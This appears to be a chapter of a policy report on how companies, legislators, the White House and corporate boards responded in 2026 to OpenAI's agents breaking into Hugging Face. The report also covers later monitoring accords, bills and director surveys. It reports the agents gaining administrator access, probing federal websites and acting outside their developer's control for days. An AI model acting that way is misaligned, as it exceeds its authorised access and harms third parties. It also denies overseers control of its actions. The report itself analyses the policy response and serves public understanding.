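OpenAI hardly needed to believe in catastrophic risk to call a halt after the July break-in. Its agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, and any company would stop a programme that did that. Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he was sure there was no malicious intent, but OpenAI would have looked reckless in court if it had carried on as before and its agents had broken in somewhere else.

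The September pause has similar explanations. By then lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, so a second escape was a political problem as well as a technical one. OpenAI probably shelved GPT-6.1 Astra simply for commercial reasons, since a company that pays for an agent to handle its email or accounts doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI clearly had these customers in mind when it reported that the ChatGPT version of its safeguards could make attacks on surrounding systems more than a hundred times less likely.

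OpenAI's own rules partly explain what happened to Astra, because the company had promised to pause at the Critical level. But the rules explain less than they seem to, because OpenAI could have changed them and chose not to. Anthropic had rewritten a similar promise in February when it became inconvenient.

Other decisions are harder to explain without real concern about future models. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold after the two-week pause ended, although customers couldn't see that run and rivals could use the time to catch up. It also took on the ongoing cost of monitoring. Fear of another lawsuit or scandal might explain some of this, but a company that cared only about appearances could have protected its image with less delay and expense.

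Letting outsiders in is also hard to explain as publicity. Investigators drew their own conclusions from OpenAI's transcripts and published findings that embarrassed the company. Amodei says that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, a step the White House accord of September also encouraged. If these evaluators can publish what they find, they could eventually check claims such as the date of a delayed training run.

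Anthropic's delay is the action that belief in the risk explains best, because the company had no fresh incident to answer for, no rival had agreed to wait, and it had already dropped its promise to pause. The delay also has a commercial motive, since better security for model weights protects Anthropic's most valuable asset from theft. Moving more than 100 people away from improving its products is harder to explain commercially, though only Anthropic can confirm that they moved. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of that belief than the original six weeks, because the company now has public shareholders who could object.

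## Governments and legislatures after the agent break-ins

Between July and December 2026, officials and legislators mostly left Anthropic and OpenAI to decide what to pause and for how long, though they could have made some of those decisions themselves. They did open inquiries, sign an accord and promise bills. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, may not explain all of these actions.

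The timing of government decisions helps show whether the break-in prompted them. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, so decisions officials made before the disclosure cannot have been reactions to it. Later decisions are weaker evidence, because legislators may have drafted a law in January and passed it in October.

### State laws that came first

The governor of Illinois signed a law on 6 July requiring AI safety audits. A law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), suggests that recent cyber breaches by AI agents helped to prompt a wave of state laws, including the Illinois one. The Hugging Face breach can't have played a part in Illinois, because it was disclosed ten days after the signing, but earlier breaches, such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, may have.

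New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, also came too early to be a response to the break-in. The legal news site Mondaq reported in April that the state had finalised it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California enacted laws in the autumn that set up a process for validating AI auditors, so the break-in could have influenced them. But most California bills begin in the winter, so the sponsors had probably started work well before July. The break-in may still have helped them win votes.

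Mythos is a better candidate in Illinois because Anthropic announced it three months before the signing, but the timing alone can't show that it had any effect.

### Hawley's letter

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, comes closest to naming the break-in as his reason for acting. On 9 September he wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI to open an investigation by the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions, wanted answers and records by 1 October, and cited "new, disturbing evidence" as grounds for the inquiry.

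The break-in had been public for seven weeks when Senator Hawley opened his probe of OpenAI. He cited new evidence from an outside examination that researchers from METR and Redwood Research had released two weeks earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The Senate's summer recess may explain part of the delay, but the independent findings seem to have moved him more than OpenAI's original announcement did.

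Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, but the investigators hadn't tried to establish when OpenAI found out. The warnings that OpenAI missed in May and early July give this claim some support, although failing to understand a warning is different from ignoring it. Hawley also complained that the investigators had been unable to query the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

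He and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models a year earlier, so the incident didn't convert him. In Kingdon's terms, he was a policy entrepreneur, and the incident gave him a much better problem to attach his solution to.

*Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, suggests a second trigger. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Hawley is unlikely to have prepared his letter overnight, so the resignation probably explains the attention the letter received better than it explains his decision to write it. The resignation may have influenced the wording, since Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI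 over Hugging Face breach*).

Other members of Congress acted the same week. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, cited the break-in when he asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess OpenAI's models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. He argued that the heads of the AI companies themselves admit the technology is escaping their control. His argument fits Vinsel's description of critics who repeat what the sellers say, but by September there was also independent evidence that agents had been out of OpenAI's control for days.

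In April Vice President Vance had worried about people using AI to attack hospitals and water plants, but these senators were worried about AI systems that had attacked someone without being told to. Before July, they could have pointed to few examples of that risk outside a laboratory.

### An inquiry that was already open

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. If so, the incident did not prompt the inquiry, though it may have widened it or made it more newsworthy.

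Four days after that confirmation, President Trump appointed the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to a task force whose stated aim is to keep America ahead in AI. His two jobs could conflict if the inquiry finds something that would slow down a leading company.

### From no guardrails to a voluntary accord

Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development on 12 September. Within two days Trump had dismissed AI guardrails, and Axios reported his view that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI. Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it with him. The six do not include anyone from Microsoft, whose chief executive had joined Vance's call in April.

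Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes the four layers of oversight in the one-page accord. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses both, and a committee of the company's board reviews the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

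The break-ins probably influenced at least one part of it. According to Crowell & Moring, the controls in the first layer are meant partly to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. Biden's 2023 voluntary commitments focused on testing models before release, which would have done little about the July incident because, as Reuters noted, the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. Trump's June order has the same gap, since it gives the government access to a model before outside partners receive it, and OpenAI was never going to give this model to outside partners. Four days before the signing, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed federal websites, which gave the government a complaint of its own.

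Most of the other terms already existed in some form. Amodei and Altman had promised to admit outside evaluators, Illinois had passed a law on audits, and many developers had internal safety teams.

There is little sign that Trump himself had become more worried. On the day he signed, he said the United States should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. In December iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, reported that he did not share the fear that people could lose control of AI. He could sign the accord without changing his mind because it doesn't slow anyone down. Crowell & Moring thought the White House had gone "in the other direction" from the June order. That seems too strong, since the June order was also voluntary, but that order gave government agencies a part in examining models, while the accord leaves this to the companies and the auditors they hire.

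### The Super Intelligence Force and the December dates

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by the beginning of February 2027.

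The task force's timing fits a response to the break-ins, but Trump presented it as a way to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". The intelligence director is an unusual choice to run a consultation with consumers and churches, but the choice makes more sense if the administration's main concern is foreign rivals. The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton's, and its purpose also suggests that concern. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. No foreign state or criminal told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so a repeat of that incident would apparently fall outside its work.

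On 3 December administration officials met representatives of the six companies and set dates for carrying out the accord. According to the White House summary in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting its controls in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance.

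The accord's deadlines make it easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the deadlines are close, and four weeks is a short time to choose a firm, agree on what it may see and give it secure access. A company that meets the first deadline may have done little more than sign a contract. The White House's summary specifies no penalty for missing a deadline.

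### Self-policing and its critics

Trump said in September that the companies "understand that they have to self-police." The best argument for letting them do so is probably that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. If Congress wrote detailed audit rules now, it might lock a poor method into law for years. The accord allows its steps to become law over time, after companies and auditors have learned what works.

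Self-policing is also quicker to agree on than legislation. Six executives and a president agreed over lunch on four layers of oversight, while Congress has been discussing AI rules since at least 2023. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, and Congress did little to follow up. Supporters of light regulation can add Vance's old argument about China, although an audit delays a company far less than a pause does.

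Critics reply that companies keep voluntary promises only while it suits them. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its pledge to pause seven months before it signed the accord. Each company also picks and pays its own auditor, which does not have to publish anything, and the directors on the board committee owe their duties to the company.

The government has been secretive too. A White House official told Semafor that the voluntary review framework required by Trump's June order had been finished on schedule by 1 August, but the White House wouldn't say whether it planned to publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies outside the briefings might therefore have to decide whether to opt into a scheme they hadn't read. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation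 (ARI), asked the administration to release the framework, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's review of AI models and that Congress needed the text while it was writing rules.

Competition law is a further difficulty for both sides. Companies that meet regularly to set standards may look like a cartel, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the laboratories' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute could protect legitimate cooperation on safety, so the companies might have reason to want legislation even if they dislike its other provisions.

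The Hugging Face case supports the critics' view of internal teams and partly supports the defenders' view of outside auditors. OpenAI didn't act on what its own staff had seen, while the outside investigators published findings that a senator could use. They did this without any law, but OpenAI limited what they examined. An auditor under the accord will be useful if it gets at least as much access as those investigators had, but the accord doesn't guarantee that.

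### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues thought voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI.

The mandate comes mainly from an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor. Reports differ on what the issue was. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, write that voters were rating data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) has "AI data centers", while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* and Lau and colleagues have "AI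 and data centers". The last wording suggests that voters were judging AI in general. "AI data centers" is the most likely description, because CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses it for a very similar finding. The two findings may share a source, since NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) mentions that SSRS polled voters for several news outlets at once.

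People can oppose data centres without worrying about rogue agents. According to Reason, voters' main worry about data centres is that they will raise electricity prices. Earlier CBS polling found concern about the environment and local resources. Most voters think AI does more harm than good, and those voters also tend to oppose having a data centre nearby. But Brendan Steinhauser didn't mention loss of control when he told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for fears about jobs, livelihoods and energy prices, even though he campaigns for AI safeguards and would benefit from a broader reading of the opposition.

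A majority calling something a major factor is also less impressive than it sounds, because voters could choose as many major factors as they liked. Roughly nine in ten chose government corruption and the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). In an October NBC poll, 3 per cent picked AI data centres as the single most important issue facing the country. Trump's approval stood at 38 per cent in the early exit polls, the economy was the top concern, and most voters thought the war with Iran was a mistake. These results are hard to reconcile with an investment strategist's comment to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

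Voters did reject data centres when asked about them directly. Of 41 local ballot measures to restrict them, all but one or two passed, depending on the source. Some were bans or moratoriums, and others only advised officials. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with tough positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Even so, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left the parties less to argue about.

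Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, was one of them. In 2025 he said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", and in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He changed his position as the backlash grew, so he is a clear case of a leader whom voters moved. It is less clear whether he believed in the change. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and Gina Hinojosa, the opponent who went on to beat him, called the halt a pause "in name only".

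Democrats had begun to unite around the issue about a year before the election, when OpenAI's agents had not yet attacked anyone, so none of this can have started with the break-ins.

### Congress before the new majority

In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. More than two dozen members have joined. They plan to write AI bills and, when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, to find out quickly what happened and inform Congress. The second task seems to be a response to the summer, when legislators waited weeks for an independent account. But the caucus would rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. As an informal group, it has no power to demand documents, so a company could decline to help.

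The FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would go further than the accord by putting similar provisions on internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation into law. Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill. The new version would override only weaker state laws and require companies to report more safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

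The break-ins could explain the reporting rules, but Amodei's September essay would better explain the rules on self-improvement. The election may explain more than the break-ins or the essay, because Trahan needed fewer Republican votes in the House after it, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes.

She would still need Republican votes to make it law. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so someone will have to introduce it again. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats don't have the votes for either, and Trump has said repeatedly that he doesn't want to slow AI down.

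Democrats can hold hearings without his consent, and they plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. However, they have also promised to investigate Nvidia, which dominated the technology news in November because of its sales to China and its chief executive's resignation and return 11 days later. Downs would have expected a new scandal to draw attention away from an older alarm. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on it.

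### Other governments

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council about the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. A believer in criti-hype would expect company heads to give such a briefing, but Altman's appearance is harder to describe as good advertising because his company's agents had caused the trouble.

Two days later, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on the subject. The channel's purpose suggests that officials had the summer's events in mind. But trade was also on the agenda, and both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so talking to each other about dangerous AI wasn't a new idea. iDNES.cz ran a headline saying that Trump and Xi had agreed on the need for safety measures. Trump had rejected guardrails at home less than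 two weeks before. These positions are easier to reconcile if he objects to restraining American companies rather than to safety measures in general.

Britain, which hosted the first AI safety summit, still had no bill on frontier AI almost two months after the break-in became public, and the government's update of 7 September didn't list one. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights. British ministers could respond to the same incident as Hawley, and they had an institute that had been testing frontier models for almost three years. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts when the problem is visible but no minister has a bill ready.

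### Binding, voluntary or only announced

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Could the Hugging Face break-in have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | Binding | No, the governor signed it on 6 July |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No, it was final by April |
| California's laws on AI auditors | Binding | It may have helped them to pass |
| Local limits on data centres | Mostly binding, some advisory | No, the backlash is older |
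| Federal review framework | Voluntary | No, Trump ordered it in June |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Probably in part |
| Super Intelligence Force's report | Announced | Possibly |
| US–China incident channel | Announced | Possibly |
| Reworked FRONTIER Act | Draft | Possibly, along with the election |
| Sanders's ban and pause | Announced | Probably in part |

The binding American rules on AI developers come from the states, and some may not last. In a December 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and many in the industry originally wanted a federal law to replace them. Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws stay in force, which may be one reason her Republican co-author has not yet backed it.

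## Company boards: risk filings and surveys of directors and executives

At most large companies, which neither build nor regulate frontier models, directors and executives decide how much AI to buy, how quickly to install it and what to tell shareholders about it. Two widely quoted figures make them look far more worried than they used to be. The share of S&P 500 companies that list AI as a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 83 per cent in 2025. In an American survey in June 2026, 65 per cent of public-company directors put AI among their board's top issues, up from 27 per cent in early 2025.

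Neither figure measures fear of harm from AI systems. A company can list AI as a risk because it might waste money on the technology, and a board can discuss AI without mentioning attacks or systems getting out of control.

### What the S&P 500 figure counts

American public companies file an annual report called a Form 10-K, which has a "Risk Factors" section on what could hurt the business and its investors. For *S&P 500 AI-Related Risk Factor Disclosure* (Morrison, 2025), the Conference Board, a business think tank, worked with the data firm ESGAUGE to examine that section and count the companies that reported at least one material risk connected with AI.

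Vien (2025) reported in Fortune that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI risks rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 58 per cent in 2024. For 2025, the Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* gives 72 per cent, using reports available by 15 August, and its *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives 83 per cent, using data up to December. The later count presumably includes companies that file in the autumn, but it's unclear whether they account for the whole 11-point difference.

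The 83 per cent figure, which the Conference Board published on 22 April 2026, can't reflect a reaction to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos two weeks earlier, because the data stop in December 2025. In early 2027, most large American companies will file their first annual reports since Mythos and the agent break-ins.

The most common warning was about reputation, which 38 per cent of companies mentioned in the August 2025 count. They feared, for example, that an AI project would fail to deliver what they had promised or that a chatbot would say something inappropriate to a customer. Another 41 companies warned of changing regulation, and 24 warned of intellectual property risks such as copyright lawsuits.

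The Conference Board found that 20 per cent of companies mentioned AI-related cybersecurity risks in 2025, the same share as in 2024. The share mentioning any AI risk rose by 14 percentage points, so cybersecurity concerns don't explain the increase. None of the categories is for loss of control. The closest covers six companies with miscellaneous legal concerns, including who would be liable if an autonomous AI system caused harm.

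This is partly because risk factors are meant to tell investors what might reduce the value of their shares, so a director who was very worried about rogue agents would have little reason to mention it in a retailer's 10-K. The increase may also reflect companies' greater exposure to AI, without anyone having changed their mind about the technology. A company that used no AI in 2022 and runs its customer service on it in 2025 has more that can go wrong.

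### Wording that would fit any company

National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive", but argues that the risks companies choose to highlight are still revealing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the filings, changed its rules in 2020 because risk factors had become long and generic. A study of the results by Deloitte and the University of Southern California found that 20 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed three or more AI-related risks, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*.

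*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports, classes a sentence as boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in any other company's report, such as "AI poses risks to our business that we continue to monitor." A sentence that names a particular danger or regulation but not what the company is doing about it gets a middle rating. The S&P 500 percentage doesn't make this distinction, so a boilerplate sentence counts as much as a page of detail.

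The same problem exists outside the biggest companies. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) searched about 7,000 filings a year for AI-related keywords and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to over 43 per cent for 2024. Companies mostly file their reports on 2024 in 2025, so the comparable figure for the S&P 500 is 72 per cent. Many of the disclosures were generic or gave no details of how the company would reduce the risk.

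Some companies may have used AI to write parts of their risk filings. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million risk-factor sentences from 2019 to 2024, which found that AI-generated text rose 38 per cent after ChatGPT's launch.

A specific sentence can also describe the risk of using too little AI, or using it too late, which is quite different from the risks that alarmed Bessent or Amodei. Disney, for example, warned investors in its report for the year to September 2025 that it might not adapt successfully to new technologies, according to the law firm Pomerantz (2026).

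### Directors before and after Mythos

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) asks American directors every quarter for the top business issues on their board's agenda. It trains and advises directors, so it benefits if they feel they have a lot to learn. But its survey is more useful than most because the NACD has asked the same question since before Mythos.

The survey round of 16 to 30 June 2026 had 132 respondents from public companies, who could each choose up to five issues. Sikora (2026), in *NACD Quarterly Survey*, compares their 65 per cent with 27 per cent in early 2025. The questions match. NACD (2025) doesn't state a limit of five for the earlier round, but its percentages add up to 415, so respondents chose about four issues each on average. The 32 per cent that NACD published in 2025 included private companies, so it isn't comparable with the 65 per cent, though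 the two are often compared.

| When NACD asked | Public-company directors choosing AI | All directors choosing AI | All directors choosing cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 27% | 32% | 30% |
| 19 March to 1 April 2026 | 54% | 59% | 40% |
| 16 to 30 June 2026 | 65% | 68% | 42% |

The middle round, the first-quarter *NACD Quarterly Survey* (Sikora, 2026), closed six days before Anthropic announced Mythos. By then the public-company figure had already risen by 27 of the eventual 38 points. Interest in AI had grown steadily throughout 2025, reaching 39 per cent of all directors in the second quarter and just under 50 per cent in the third (Sikora, *NACD Quarterly Survey, Q3 2025*, 2025). NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) found that more than 62 per cent of directors said their full boards set aside time to discuss AI.

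Sikora calls the launch of Mythos "clearly a driving factor" in June, and one director mentioned "Mythos and AI-driven threats". The percentages give less clear support. The share of public-company directors citing AI rose from 54 per cent (58 of 108) to 65 per cent (86 of 132), but if opinion hadn't changed, two random samples of these sizes would still differ by at least that much about 7 times in 100. Even without Mythos, the earlier trend of nearly seven points a quarter would have taken the share to about 60 per cent.

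Any effect of Mythos should be clearest in the cybersecurity answers. The share choosing cybersecurity rose from 38 to 43 per cent among public companies, which could easily be chance, and fell from 43 to 39 per cent among private companies. Directors could choose only five issues, so some of the June increases may have occurred because other concerns had faded. Geopolitical volatility, for example, dropped by ten points among public companies as the United States and Iran began to negotiate.

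Mythos may well have moved AI slightly higher on boards' agendas, but these surveys can't establish that it did. Most directors presumably learned about the model from the news or their own security staff, unlike the bank chiefs whom Bessent and Powell warned in person. The June round ended two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, so it provides no evidence about the effect of rogue agents.

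### Returns, reputation and falling behind

Directors' comments show what they mean by "AI" better than the percentages do. In December 2025 NACD sorted the comments into four groups. According to Sikora (2026), cutting costs and creating value came first, followed by the risks of using AI, such as unintended behaviour and effects on the workforce, and then by attackers' use of it. One director asked, "Where is the ROI?" (return on investment). Three months earlier another had complained to NACD about "hype and misrepresentation by the providers", so some boards were discussing AI because they doubted the providers' claims.

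In June, private-company directors chose AI more often than public-company directors did, at 74 per cent, and cybersecurity slightly less often. NACD quotes one private-company director on "a constant shift of innovation". This looks more like worry about competitors than about danger.

Advisers encourage that worry. In a survey by the accounting firm BDO, boards said they expected their biggest challenge to be keeping pace with AI and other new technology (Jaeger, *BDO 2026 Board Survey*, 2026). In November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the law firm A&O Shearman told boards that moving too slowly was one of the biggest risks they faced (*The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond*, 2026). That may be sound advice for a company whose rivals are cutting their costs, but a director who follows it will report being concerned about AI while trying to install more of it.

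The Conference Board surveyed 1,732 senior executives around the world, including 771 chief executives, between 10 October and 24 November 2025. Asked which social, demographic and technological changes could hurt their business in 2026, 30 per cent of chief executives and 39 per cent of board members named AI, more than named any other change. The Conference Board's *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026* interprets this as concern that companies are adopting AI faster than they can manage it, with uneven returns and too few skilled staff. Respondents apparently just picked items from a list, so this explanation is the researchers' own. The Conference Board serves company leaders, who are the natural buyers of advice on managing AI. The question was about damage to respondents' own businesses, so the answers could hardly show whether they feared for anyone else.

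PwC asked about harm more directly. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), published in September, had about 600 respondents from the boards of American public companies. It asked which AI-related risks most concerned them as overseers, with up to three choices:

- 69 per cent chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property
- 44 per cent chose large investments without clear returns
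- 35 per cent chose relying so much on AI that human judgement weakens

The first option combines hacking, leaked customer records and copyright disputes, so it is unclear how many of the 69 per cent were thinking of an attack. Wasted investment, a purely financial worry, came second. PwC also sells advice on AI and cybersecurity.

The recruitment firm Egon Zehnder surveyed chief executives before and after both Mythos and the break-ins. In its October 2026 release, 48 per cent of 843 chief executives called "the adoption and impact of AI" an extremely critical challenge, up from 37 per cent in 2025. The increase is too large to dismiss, but the phrase covers both buying AI and being harmed by it. Half of them also named AI investment as one of the three most important changes they were making, which they probably would not have done if they had mainly become afraid of the technology.

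None of these results covers whether AI could destroy humanity, which Yale asked chief executives in 2023. It is therefore unknown whether business leaders have become more or less worried about catastrophe since then.

### From incident to policy

An IBM survey comes closer to measuring how companies respond to AI incidents. Between 14 and 24 September 2026, the polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to IBM, 80 per cent said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior executives in the past year. Of the organisations where that had happened, 40 per cent changed their AI governance policy in response.

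AI had the attention of most of the executives, but it led to a new policy for fewer than a third of them. The 40 per cent who reported a change of policy are a share of the 80 per cent who reported an incident. Out of every 100 executives, 32 therefore reported both an incident and a change of policy, and 48 reported an incident without a change of policy.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. As Market Business News points out, a company can respond by retraining staff or fixing software without changing its policy. Its existing policy may also have worked. But a policy change can be just an added paragraph that staff don't read, so some of the 32 per cent may have done less than companies that left their policies unchanged.

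The 80 per cent figure is also less alarming than it sounds. IBM counted agent failures, exposed data, security breaches and wrong decisions by AI systems, and a single incident reaching senior management was enough. A chief information officer probably hears about faulty software every week. The figures are executives' own unaudited reports, and several respondents could work for the same organisation. There was no comparable figure from before April or July 2026 to show whether incidents had become more common. IBM also has a commercial interest in finding that big companies have many incidents and weak governance, because it sells AI systems and advice on governing them.

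The survey also asked what organisations do when they want to introduce AI before their rules are ready. A third said they delay, which is a real sacrifice if they really do it, while 56 per cent said they carry on within agreed limits while they develop the rules. Ninety-eight per cent had made someone at board level responsible for AI risk. Yet when IBM asked who would answer for harm done by an AI agent, only 17 per cent gave the most common reply, the head of information or technology.

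External rules seem to matter a lot. In the EU, 41 per cent of executives said they were speeding up spending on governance ahead of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which take effect in December 2027. In Britain, the most common reason for such spending was the expectations of industry regulators, at 27 per cent. A company can therefore strengthen its controls because a regulator will ask about them, even if its directors have never thought much about Mythos or Hugging Face.

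### Pressure to go faster

Executives who are nervous about AI may still feel unable to slow down. In a survey by the software company Dataiku, described in Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI*, 80 per cent of chief executives felt their jobs depended on delivering clear successes with AI this year. In the same survey, 57 per cent thought an AI failure could set off a crisis that lost customers' trust or damaged their brand. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37 per cent held both views.

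Much of this pressure comes from boards. In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Associations Now also describes, 61 per cent of chief executives thought their boards were rushing into AI, and a third thought their boards overestimated how many human abilities it could replace. In PwC's survey, according to OKdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, 75 per cent of directors said the information they got on AI spending and its returns was mediocre, poor or nonexistent.

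Dataiku sells AI software and Boston Consulting Group sells advice on using it, so both gain if executives feel rushed. But chief executives had little reason to invent a complaint about their own boards, because boards can dismiss them.

Promises about AI have probably influenced company boards more than warnings have. KPMG surveyed more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries, and only 11 per cent said they were turning AI into measurable results at scale, according to A&O Shearman. Boards that keep pressing for AI despite these results are acting mostly on what they expect it to do. They may be right, since companies often take years to learn how to use a new technology.

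### Directors, meetings and insurance

Boards that had become seriously worried about AI would probably recruit people who understand it. The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5 per cent in 2021 to only 2.7 per cent in 2025, while the share with cybersecurity expertise rose from 15 to 27 per cent. Some directors whom companies describe as technology experts surely know about AI too, but only 21 per cent of the 130 executives in the same report expected their company to add directors with AI or technology expertise.

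The directors PwC surveyed had similar priorities. Although 71 per cent said their board needed stronger AI skills, only 27 per cent considered specialist expertise very important in a new director, while 81 per cent considered fitting in with the board's culture very important. These answers may be consistent, because a board can also gain AI skills by hiring an adviser or taking a course. Board seats are scarce, and appointing an AI specialist would mean giving up somebody else.

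Boards have done more about cybersecurity. OKdiario reports that in the previous year 58 per cent of PwC's respondents had begun meeting their company's security chief more often, and 44 per cent had clarified who must be told about a serious cyber incident. Both steps would be sensible responses to Mythos, but they take little effort. Since 93 per cent of these directors were concerned about a cyber incident in the next three years, many boards would probably have taken them without Mythos.

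Insurance would be a better test, because a company that expects losses has a reason to pay for cover. Ruiz (2026), in *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026*, written for the insurance broker WTW, writes that AI risks are rising rapidly on board agendas while many boards lack both the skills and the insurance to deal with them. WTW earns money when companies buy more cover, so we would expect it to find a shortage. Still, a company needs some idea of what it might lose before it buys cover, and in IBM's survey only 37 per cent of executives had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in their AI governance could cost.

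## Briefings, talks and message tests: attempts to measure a change of mind

The surveys of company directors measured how much attention AI was getting, but couldn't link that attention to anything a particular director had seen or heard. A few studies come closer to measuring persuasion, among American national security officials, state legislators, British parliamentarians, the audience at a book talk and small groups of voters. Only the study of state legislators had a randomly chosen comparison group, and it took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

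### National security officials in mid-2026

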